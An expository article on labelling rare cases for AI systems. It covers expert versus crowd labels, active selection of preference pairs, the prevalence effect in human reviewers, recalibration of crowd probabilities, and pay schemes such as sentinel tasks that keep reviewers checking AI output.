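A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement II*, a Brandeis University lecture, Zhao (2026) gives the example of two people who agree on 25 of 30 labels, or 83%. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is 0.67. The correction is larger when one label is rare. Two people who each call a random 95% of ads benign will agree on 90.5% of ads, but their kappa is 0.

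Krause and Chang tested two small versions of Google's Gemini model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier and a harder task. As a baseline, they trained each model on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, non-specialists who do small online tasks. About 95% of those labels were benign. They compared this with training on about 450 expert-labelled examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

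| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model's agreement with the experts rose by 55 to 65% with a tiny fraction of the labels. The smaller model did about as well as before, also with far fewer labels. No model agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other.

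The experiment doesn't support the 10,000-fold reduction in the title. It cut the number of labels from 100,000 to between 250 and 450, a 222- to 400-fold reduction, whereas a 10,000-fold reduction would have left ten. Krause and Chang attribute the higher figure to production systems with larger models, but give no data for them.

The reduction is smaller when counted in other ways. Two experts rated each example, so the number of human judgements fell by a factor of only 111 to 200. The number of positive examples (violations) fell by a factor of 28 to 50, from about 5,000 in the crowd-labelled set to between 100 and 180 in the expert-labelled set, where about 40% of examples were positive. The remaining factor of eight in the reduction in examples comes from showing people a smaller share of benign ads.

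It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ads, because the two training sets also differed in who labelled them and in how many ads were positive. Google could have isolated the effect of active learning by having experts label 450 random ads. I'd expect that comparison to favour active learning, because at a base rate under 1% the random set would contain fewer than five violations.

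The test set came from the same overlaps as the training examples, so the kappas measure performance on confusing ads rather than on ordinary traffic.

Expert labelling still looks economical. At an illustrative 10 cents per crowd label, 100,000 labels cost $10,000. Google could pay experts between $11 and $20 per judgement before the expert training set cost more, and the larger model would also be better. A small set is also quicker to replace when a policy changes or a new kind of bad ad appears.

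However, Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above about 0.8. The larger model still improved on the harder task, where the experts fell just short of this. The clinicians who scored OpenAI's mental health responses agreed 71 to 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54 if good and bad scores were equally common. For some of the rare cases that matter most, there may be no experts who agree at a kappa of 0.8.

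### Choosing which answers to compare

Chatbot developers have a different choice to make. For any question, they can generate many answers, and they have to decide which two a labeller should compare. Most of them assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden quality score *r* and

*probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

People pick the better answer 55% of the time when the gap in quality is 0.2, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

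In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found large gains from choosing answer pairs well. They had 30 language models of varying quality answer each prompt. They then used a reward model to predict each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and chose one pair of answers per prompt. To compare several ways of choosing, they fine-tuned a chatbot directly on the resulting preferences and trained a separate reward model on them. The table gives the improvement over the starting model's benchmark score.

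| How the pair is chosen | Fine-tuned chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both probably good (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a small model against a large one (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

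With the two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match the full dataset. The older active methods did worse than random choice for fine-tuning because they often paired two strong answers, which gave the chatbot little to learn from.

DeltaQwen uses no purchased judgements and instead assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This produced the best fine-tuned chatbot in the table, but the method did much less well with other fine-tuning algorithms and badly at training reward models. Where a free assumption like this works, a buyer has little reason to pay for labels.

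*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, the chatbot generated both answers during training. The active method chose the prompts on which the chatbot was least certain, and then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap. Across several small models and tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, this method had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, also cite recent work in which active learning failed to beat random sampling on various language tasks.

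Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of choosing pairs. When they trained one of the weaker models, Gemma-2B, to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average. Accuracy barely changed with chosen pairs. Stronger models showed much smaller differences.

Both teams used language models or reward models instead of human labellers for every judgement, which let them run far more comparisons than they could have paid people to make.

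Zhou and Biyik tested labels from a program and from people. Their models learned which of two short robot movements was better, from 8 initial comparisons and 60 further ones. A program made most of the judgements by comparing the movements' true scores, with some deliberate errors. On these labels, three of the five methods learned significantly faster from chosen questions than from random ones. Their own method was the best or joint best overall, but its advantage from choosing questions was not statistically significant. They then repeated the experiment with crowdsourced human judgements. With these, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the preferences well.

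### Why the results differ

Active learning sometimes works with human labels. Zhao and Jun tested their method on a public Anthropic dataset in which people had compared chatbot answers, revealing the stored labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their method predicted people's choices more accurately than random sampling and four other methods. Its reward models also did better when used to pick the best of eight answers, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

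Zhou and Biyik suspect that their crowd was the problem. Different people wanted different things, but each model assumed a single set of preferences. A contradictory label does more damage if the algorithm uses it to choose the next question. They had only 68 labels in all, slightly more than Zhao and Jun collected in every batch, so there was little chance to recover.

The variety of the candidate answers probably explains much of the disagreement about chatbots. Melikidze et al. and Oh et al. both tested methods that look for large gaps in quality. Such gaps exist among answers from 30 different models, but they are harder to find between two answers from the same chatbot, which are usually much more alike. Oh et al. suggest that the chatbot's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to do well.

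Which examples to label also depends on what the labels are for. Zhao and Jun argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs, because the developer already knows which answer wins when the gap is large. Their method scores each pair by the uncertainty of the estimated gap minus the estimate's distance from zero, then selects the pair with the highest score for labeling. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, one with a gap of 0.1 and the rest with a gap of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that considers only uncertainty needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get them all right, because it keeps selecting the easy pairs. Zhao and Jun's method needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

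This makes sense if the aim is to predict every preference correctly. In fine-tuning, the chatbot learns to imitate the preferred answer and avoid the other, so it learns more from pairs with a clear contrast. InfoMax fits this explanation, since it did worse than random selection for fine-tuning but about as well as random selection for reward models. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaUCB sought large gaps and still produced the best reward model.

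Near-ties also take many human votes to settle. If people pick the better answer 55% of the time, it takes about 270 independent votes for the majority to be right with 95% probability. The value of information from settling a near-tie is often low, because choosing the slightly worse answer does little harm.

Whether active selection is worth its computing cost depends on the price of a label. Making each round 20 times slower isn't worthwhile if a language model supplies labels for a fraction of a cent, but if a psychiatrist supplies them, the extra computing may cost less than one additional label.

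None of these preference experiments focused on rare cases. Random pairs did well partly because a chatbot can learn something from almost any two answers. But when 9,999 examples in 10,000 are ordinary, almost every random label repeats what the model has already learned. The negative results are therefore weak evidence against active learning for rare cases, and Google's experiment is more relevant despite its flaws.

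### A few good labels or many weak ones

Crowd labels work well for some tasks, although Google's result might suggest they are a false economy. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) had large numbers of non-experts read and interpret political texts, and got results comparable to experts'. Averaging makes this possible. If each crowdworker is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. A single expert with 90% accuracy is then worth up to nine times the price of a crowdworker.

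Averaging is less effective when the cases are rare. Suppose reviewers as accurate as the one in the worked example, who catches 70% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, label 100,000 ads, of which 1,000 are violations. They flag 700 violations and 4,950 benign ads, so only 12% of the flagged ads are violations. Labelling another 100,000 ads doubles both numbers and leaves the share at 12%. Taking the majority of three labels on each ad raises the share to 52% but triples the labelling cost.

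Even that assumes labelers make independent errors, and clickbait that fools one untrained reader will probably fool most of them. One expert who knows the trick is therefore more useful than any number of untrained readers.

Developers also save experts' time by having a model suggest a label for the expert to check. According to slides from a short course run by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), this can bias people towards the suggestion. In the slides' example, an AI reads a company's emissions as 523 when the table shows 533, and a person has to catch the error. In a loop like Google's, the experts should judge each ad without seeing the model's label, because otherwise their agreement with the model partly reflects its influence on them.

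### Why some labels should be random

An algorithm that chooses examples by the model's uncertainty will miss the model's confident mistakes. Suppose a new kind of scam ad looks nothing like the clickbait in Google's description, and the model labels all of these ads benign. They form their own group, which no clickbait group overlaps, so the loop never sends one to an expert. The test set won't reveal the problem either, because it comes from the same overlaps. Agreement with the experts could keep rising while the model misses every one of these scams.

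Labelling randomly chosen examples can catch such failures because the choice doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where to look. It also shows how often the system fails in ordinary use, which an error rate on deliberately difficult examples can't. If 3,000 random cases contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one case in 1,000 is a failure, provided the labellers would have recognised a failure.

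However, random search still takes R labels on average to find one violation. If experts label 1,000 ads a day and choose 100 of them at random, a violation that makes up one ad in 10,000 will take 100 days on average to find, and about 300 days to find with 95% probability.

A developer can speed this up by giving every ad a known chance of selection, with higher chances for suspicious ads, and weighting each label by the inverse of that chance. A selected ad that had a 1% chance counts as 100 ads. The weighted labels give an unbiased estimate of the overall violation rate, even though most of them come from suspicious ads. This works only if every ad has some chance of selection, so it doesn't work for a loop that draws only from overlapping groups, which can never select most ads.

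## Why labellers miss rare cases: a blood-cell experiment

Finding a rare case is only useful if the labeller recognises it. The reviewer in the worked example catches 70% of harmful actions no matter how rare they are, but real people catch a smaller share as the base rate falls. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. People say "no" more often when the thing they are looking for is rare.

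### Fewer targets, more misses

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments with the same result for mammograms, skin lesions, baggage scans and road hazards.

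Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers also added the same cases to a hospital's normal workload over many months. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and in the normal workload the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate in the test.

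The effect may be much larger for extremely rare items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

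Labellers miss rare cases mostly because of where they set their cutoff for saying "yes", not because of how well they see. Suppose each image gives a labeller an impression of how suspicious it looks. These impressions average 0 for ordinary images and 1.5 for rare cases, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The labeller says "yes" to anything above the cutoff. If half the images are rare cases, a cutoff of 0.75 produces the fewest mistakes, with 23% misses and 23% false alarms. If one image in ten is a rare case, the best cutoff is about 2.2. Raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 2.2 then reduces total mistakes from 23% to 9%, but the labeller misses 76% of the rare cases while raising false alarms on about 1% of the ordinary images.

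A labeller who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss most of the rare cases. A developer who pays for accuracy and counts every mistake equally is rewarding labellers for missing them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted their cutoff a long way towards answering "no", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests some publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the reported average.

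Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for common or rare targets, and attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. The cause matters to a buyer because statistics can correct a labeller's cutoff afterwards but can't recover what the labeller never looked at.

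### When the category widens instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. This still happened when the researchers warned them of this change or paid them to stay consistent. In other versions, people began to see neutral faces as threatening and to reject ambiguous research proposals as unethical.

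Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They ran the dot task twice with each person, once with feedback after every answer and once without, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. After the cut, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they weren't. They suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious, while people without feedback notice only that they keep saying "no" and may compensate by saying "yes" more.

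The widening is less dependable than the prevalence effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) repeated the comparison with pictures of blood cells, using 25 novices and 21 people who examine blood smears at work. With feedback, both groups said "no" more often once cancerous cells became rare, although the professionals' answers changed less. Without feedback, neither group's answers changed significantly.

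Labels such as "harmful" are probably more like "unethical" than "contains a gun", since the boundary is vague and labellers often don't learn the right answer. If so, labellers may start marking milder answers as harmful as a model improves, and the measured rate of harm would fall more slowly than the real rate. Labellers who get regular feedback, or who know that harm is rare, are more likely to miss harmful answers.

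### Why seven votes did worse than one

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether majority voting still makes up for unreliable labellers when cases are rare. Labellers had to decide whether a white blood cell was a "blast", an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists had supplied the correct answers.

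In their first study, Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Vanderbilt University students practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers told the students what share of the cells in each block was cancerous. When that share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Epping and colleagues then repeatedly drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. The majority missed more cancerous cells than the average student.

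The arithmetic is simple if every labeller is equally likely to be right. Call that probability *p*. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

A majority vote is more likely to be right than a single labeller when *p*, the chance that one labeller is right, is above 0.5, and less likely when *p* is below 0.5. Labellers missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, so *p* is 0.489. A majority of three would then miss 51.6% of these cells, a majority of seven 52.4%, and a majority of 99 59%.

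Voting can do more harm when cells vary in difficulty, as real cells do. Suppose 60% of the cancerous cells are subtle and each labeller misses 75% of them, while the other 40% are obvious and each labeller misses 15% of them. One labeller misses 51% of the cancerous cells overall, but a majority vote of seven misses 56%. With more voters, the figure approaches 60%, because the majority finds nearly every obvious cell and misses nearly every subtle one.

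In the same study, voting did reduce misses when 25% of the cells were cancerous, and it reduced false alarms even at 10%. So the extra votes failed to help, or did harm, only when it came to catching rare cases.

The majority rule is at fault, because seven answers contain more information than one. If errors were independent and a single "yes" were enough to flag a cell, seven labellers who each miss 51.1% of the rare cases would together miss 0.9%. There would also be more false alarms. If each labeller wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cells, the group would wrongly flag 30% of them.

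### Changing the known-answer items

The second study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. DiagnosUs trains and scores its labellers by mixing in images whose correct label is already known, called *known-answer items*. In the experiment, these made up a third of the images, and labellers received feedback only on these.

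Among the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were always cancerous. Epping and colleagues varied two other things, which gave four groups with a total of 290 people:

- Either 20% or 50% of the known-answer items were cancerous.
- Labellers either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that the cell was cancerous.

Labellers who answered yes or no competed on accuracy over the known-answer items. If 20% of these items are cancerous, someone who always says "no" scores 80%. These labellers missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. With those error rates, a person scores 80 to 85%, hardly better than always saying "no". If half the known-answer items are cancerous, always saying "no" scores only 50%.

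As expected, balancing the known-answer items reduced misses and raised false alarms, both for individuals and for groups of nine, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The labellers were still judging the same mixture of unlabelled cells. The change is probably an improvement when misses do more harm than false alarms.

Asking for probabilities also helped. Suppose four labellers think a cell is 90% likely to be cancerous and five think it is 30% likely. A yes/no vote would be five to four against flagging the cell, but the average probability is 57%, which is enough to flag it. When 20% of the known-answer items were cancerous, groups of nine missed far fewer cancerous cells if Epping and colleagues averaged their probabilities instead of counting their votes. The scoring rule on the slider rewarded labellers for stating the probability they believed.

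### Recalibrating the crowd

The largest improvement came from correcting the answers afterwards. *Recalibration* adjusts stated probabilities to match how often they turn out to be right. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one, the formula is:

*ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β*

It is easier to follow in terms of odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

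1. Convert the stated probability to odds.
2. Raise the odds to the power α. An α above 1 makes hesitant answers more decisive.
3. Multiply by e^β. A positive β moves every answer towards "yes".
4. Convert the result back to a probability.

A computer finds the values of α and β that make the correct answers to the known-answer items most probable, then applies those values to the images with no known answer.

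In one example from the experiment, about 75% of the cells with a crowd average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The crowd suspected these cells but underestimated how likely they were to be cancerous. A cell at 36% has odds of 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. With illustrative values of 2 for α and 2.25 for β, recalibration squares the odds to get 0.32, then multiplies by e^2.25, or about 9.5, to get 3. The corrected probability is 75%, so the cell is now flagged. A cell at 10% stays at about 10%. Recalibration can therefore remove many misses while adding few false alarms.

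Epping and colleagues recalibrated each labeller's answers separately, then averaged the answers of nine labellers, then recalibrated the average. The table gives approximate results for the groups whose known-answer items were 20% cancerous. An image counts as flagged if its probability or its share of "yes" votes is above 50%.

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
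| One person, recalibrated | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then averaged | 55% | below 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | 9% | 3% |

Recalibrating individuals alone led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had answered too few known-answer items for a stable correction, and that the method can overcorrect when positives are rare.

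There is probably a more basic reason as well. If only 20% of cells are cancerous and labellers are unreliable, a well-calibrated labeller will seldom give a probability above 50%, even for a suspicious cell. Suppose nine such labellers each say 40%. Their average is 40%, but each has seen evidence that raises the odds of cancer from 1:4 to 2:3. Even if their opinions overlap so much that they are worth only three independent ones, the combined probability is 83%. Averaging doesn't add up the evidence in this way, so it gives too low a probability, which the second recalibration corrects.

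Recalibrating the average keeps the cells in the same order from most to least suspicious, so for decisions it amounts to lowering the cutoff, from 50% to about 25% in the illustration above. A developer with only yes/no labels could try something similar by flagging a cell when at least three of nine people say "yes", although Epping and colleagues did not test this.

### Models trained on the labels

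Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each set of labels, tested them on cells they had not seen, and scored them against the specialists' answers. The classifiers mostly reproduced the labellers' bias. When 20% of the known-answer items were cancerous, classifiers trained on yes/no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Classifiers trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest cancerous cells.

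The classifiers' probabilities were less trustworthy than the labels they were trained on, whichever labels were used. Recalibrated labels still gave the best results, but a developer who relies on a model's probabilities would need to recalibrate the model too.

Two of the six authors, including Epping, work for Centaur Labs, the company that runs DiagnosUs. The company therefore has an interest in showing that its labels can be made reliable, although the study also reports that a standard yes/no crowd missed more than a quarter of the cancerous cells. The prizes were small, at $125 per contest shared among the top 12, with $1 each for the last five. Labellers with more at stake might behave differently. The study also covers only one task, with two possible answers and specialists who could supply the correct ones.

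A more serious limit is that the base rate was 20%, so R was only 5. If the recalibrated crowd kept the same error rates on messages where R is 10,000, only about one flag in 330 would be correct. Its error rates would probably get worse, judging by the baggage game.

Recalibration also gets harder as cases get rarer. The DiagnosUs set of known-answer items contained 116 cancerous cells. To include that many rare cases at their natural frequency when R is 10,000, a developer would need 1.16 million items. A smaller set with extra rare cases could work, but the developer would have to correct for the difference in base rates. If half the known-answer items are positive and only a fifth of the real stream is, uncorrected odds will be about four times too high. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a balanced set for feedback and a separate set that matches the real stream for measurement.

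### What to buy instead of more labels

Suppose a developer pays 10 cents a label for 1,000 cells, of which 100 are cancerous, and each labeller misses 51.1% of the cancerous ones. One label per cell costs $100 and misses about 51 cancerous cells. Seven labels per cell cost $700, but if labellers' errors are independent, the majority vote misses about 52, so the extra $600 doesn't help find more cancerous cells.

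The DiagnosUs results suggest better uses for the money. Collecting nine yes/no labels per image instead of one cut misses from 35–40% to 28%. Using probabilities and recalibration with the same number of labels cut misses to 9%. This adds a little work, since a slider may take longer to use than a button and somebody has to supply the known-answer items, but many platforms already use such items to check quality.

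The saving can be large when misses are expensive, as they are for the AI agent in the worked example. With a base rate of 0.01 and the same costs, if reviewers' errors matched those on DiagnosUs, a yes/no majority of nine would leave an expected loss of at least $280 per action from misses alone. The recalibrated crowd would leave a total expected loss of $149, so the better procedure would save at least $131 per action with no additional reviewers.

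*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that known-answer items can also make people search better. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. The extra displays added 20% to the work, compared with 100% for having a second person check everything.

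However, planting targets mostly helped people find similar targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, planting mainly Ts helped them much less with finding Os. Known-answer items full of familiar clickbait may therefore do little to help labellers notice a new kind of scam.

Other remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and his colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of practice with feedback and frequent targets increased detection, but they also raised false alarms. Paying more for rare targets also helps, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, although rarity affected people more than reward did. Bonuses for catching planted errors apply the same idea to AI review.

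Extra labels are still worth buying when people miss different things. In experiments by Wolfe (2024), people searching for Ts among Ls made mostly random errors, so a second reader could catch many of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cancers among screening images did no better than having two people read each image. A developer can find out which kind of error its labellers make by showing them some known-answer items twice. A second opinion will help if they miss different items each time, but if they keep missing the same ones, the money is better spent on training, feedback or someone with more expertise.

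All of these checks need rare cases with trustworthy answers. Finding 116 by random search would cost about $1.16 million at the earlier figure of $10,000 each, even if the searchers recognised every one. Spending that money on verified cases is easier to justify than spending it on repeated votes, because the developer can use each verified case to train, test and recalibrate every labeller it employs.

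## Paying reviewers when the AI is almost always right

The labellers in the blood-cell experiment had to judge each cell themselves, but many reviewers see an AI's answer first and only have to accept or correct it. If the AI is almost always right, a reviewer can accept everything without looking and still turn in nearly perfect work.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named the resulting problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in 2025. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains in its summary of their work that a firm has to pay more to keep people checking for the AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

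### Paying for correct output

Suppose the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability *e*. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it. A reviewer who earns *w* for each correct item therefore expects to gain

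*w × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2*

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *wp* and the cost at the rate *e*. The reviewer does best when the two rates are equal, at *e = wp*.

To get half effort, the firm has to pay 0.5/*p* per correct item, which is 50 units at *p* = 0.01 and 5,000 at *p* = 0.0001. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 units, and the reviewer would earn nearly all the rest without any effort. At *p* = 0.01, a reviewer expects 49.5 units per item for doing nothing and 49.625 for half effort, after subtracting its cost.

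The firm also pays more for each caught error as errors become rarer. At *p* = 0.01, a reviewer at half effort catches one error in every 200 items, so each caught error costs about 10,000 units. At *p* = 0.0001, the reviewer catches one in every 20,000 items, and each costs about 100 million units. As with the Pong Blocker, the cost grows in proportion to 1/*p*².

According to the Wharton summary, a rational firm may respond by delaying the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting the failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already shown in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an employer who needs human effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

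The summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the simple model, this greatly reduces what the firm has to pay reviewers. Suppose *p* is 0.0001 overall, but all the errors fall within a known 1% of tasks. Among those tasks *p* is 0.01, so the firm can pay 50 units on one task in 100, or 0.5 per task on average, instead of 5,000 on every task. But somebody has to know in advance where the AI will fail.

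### Other ways to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved more general versions of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't help.

For nonlinear schemes, such as a bonus for exceeding some accuracy target, they proved a weaker bound. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). This bound grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly than 1/*p*. When *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but log(1/*p*) only doubles.

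The theorems also apply to ordinary known-answer items, because the AI gets nearly all of those right too. They apply to paying reviewers for agreeing with each other as well, since reviewers who all copy the same AI agree perfectly. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* reports an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers, but those workers were not checking an AI's suggestions.

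These results assume that the reviewer never owes the firm money. If fines were possible, the firm could charge 5,000 units for each uncaught error at *p* = 0.0001. A reviewer putting in half effort would expect to lose 0.25 units per item in fines, and a salary of 0.375 units per item would cover the expected fines and the effort. But one fine would equal the pay for more than 13,000 items, and few people would accept such a contract. Firms can more easily deduct money from a promised bonus for each wrong answer, as *Raising the Stakes* (2024) did, but then the most a reviewer can lose is the bonus.

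The proof for nonlinear schemes also requires one payment rule to work at every level of AI accuracy. In theory, a firm that knows *p* can avoid the result by paying for long runs without an error. At *p* = 0.01, it could pay about 82 units if all 100 items in a batch are correct, and nothing otherwise. Half effort is then the reviewer's best choice, and the expected pay is 0.5 units per item instead of 50. At *p* = 0.0001, a batch of 10,000 items and a prize of about 8,200 units lead to the same effort and expected pay per item. However, the reviewer then has a 39% chance of earning nothing for the whole batch, and the firm has to find out whether any of the 10,000 answers is wrong, which it would not need the reviewer for if it could do it cheaply.

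### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for correcting planted errors rather than for overall accuracy. On a small share *s* of tasks, called *sentinel tasks*, the firm deliberately makes the AI's suggestion wrong and pays a bonus *b* to a reviewer who corrects it. A reviewer who can't tell which tasks are sentinels has to check all tasks equally carefully. The expected bonus is *s × b × e* per task, so the reviewer chooses *e = s × b*.

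With *s* = 0.05 and *b* = 10, effort is 0.5 whatever *p* is, and the expected bonus is 0.25 units per task. The table compares this with paying for correct output. The figures are rounded and exclude any base pay and the cost of making the sentinels.

| AI error rate *p* | Accuracy pay per task | Accuracy pay per real error caught | Sentinel bonus per task | Sentinel bonus per real error caught |
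|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1 million | 0.25 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 100 million | 0.25 | 5,000 |

Real errors still get more expensive to catch as they get rarer, because reviewers have to look through more correct answers to find each one. But the cost now grows in proportion to the rarity rather than its square.

The firm could use half as many sentinels and double the bonus for the same expected payment. That would waste less work, since the firm learns nothing new about the task when a reviewer checks a sentinel. But people who dislike risk respond less to a large, unlikely bonus.

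Sentinels also measure how carefully people check. A reviewer who does 1,000 tasks sees about 50 sentinels, and if they correct 25, their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%. At *p* = 0.0001, the same tasks contain an average of only 0.1 real errors, which would reveal almost nothing about the catch rate. Because sentinels make errors more common, they should also reduce the prevalence effect, as balanced known-answer items did in the blood-cell experiment.

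### One budget for choosing tasks and paying reviewers

Yin and colleagues combine sentinels with active learning, for a firm that wants to estimate some quantity from many items, such as the share of people who approve of a political message. The firm has to decide which items to send for review, how many sentinels to include and how large a bonus to pay, all from one budget. The method works as follows:

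1. The AI predicts the answer for every item.
2. The firm selects items for review at random, giving a higher chance to those where the AI is likely to be further off. The chance is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.
3. It turns a share *s* of the selected items into sentinels.
4. It averages the AI's predictions over all items, then adds the corrections that reviewers made on the non-sentinel items.

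Each correction gets extra weight to make up for the items nobody reviewed and the errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch half of the errors, each correction counts double. Ordinary active learning doesn't adjust for missed errors because it assumes that every label is right.

In the simple model, for a fixed share of sentinels, the best plan is to spend as much on bonuses as on base pay. If base pay is 0.25 units per item and *s* is 0.05, the best bonus is 10, as in the example above.

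Yin and colleagues tested the method on data from a survey after the 2020 US election and on protein measurements. They compared it with three baselines: human labels alone, AI predictions corrected by labels on random items, and AI predictions corrected by labels on actively chosen items. Their method needed about 80% less money on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins to reach the same precision.

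The experiments replaced human reviewers with a program that simulated people responding to bonuses as the model predicts. The researchers set pay in the baselines to produce an effort of 0.8. The results therefore show how much sentinels would save if the model were right, but give little evidence that it is. The method still beat the baselines when the simulated reviewers put in only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort.

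### Planted errors and real ones

Sentinels work only if reviewers can't recognise them all at a glance, because otherwise reviewers have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition weakens the incentive without removing it, because a reviewer's effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. In simulations where reviewers underestimated this likelihood by 20%, the method did somewhat worse but still beat the baselines.

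Better recognition would do much more damage. Suppose reviewers instantly recognise 80% of the sentinels in the example. Only about 1% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, so reviewers' effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the share of real errors they catch falls by four-fifths. The firm's measure of vigilance still improves, because reviewers now correct 82% of the sentinels, up from 50%.

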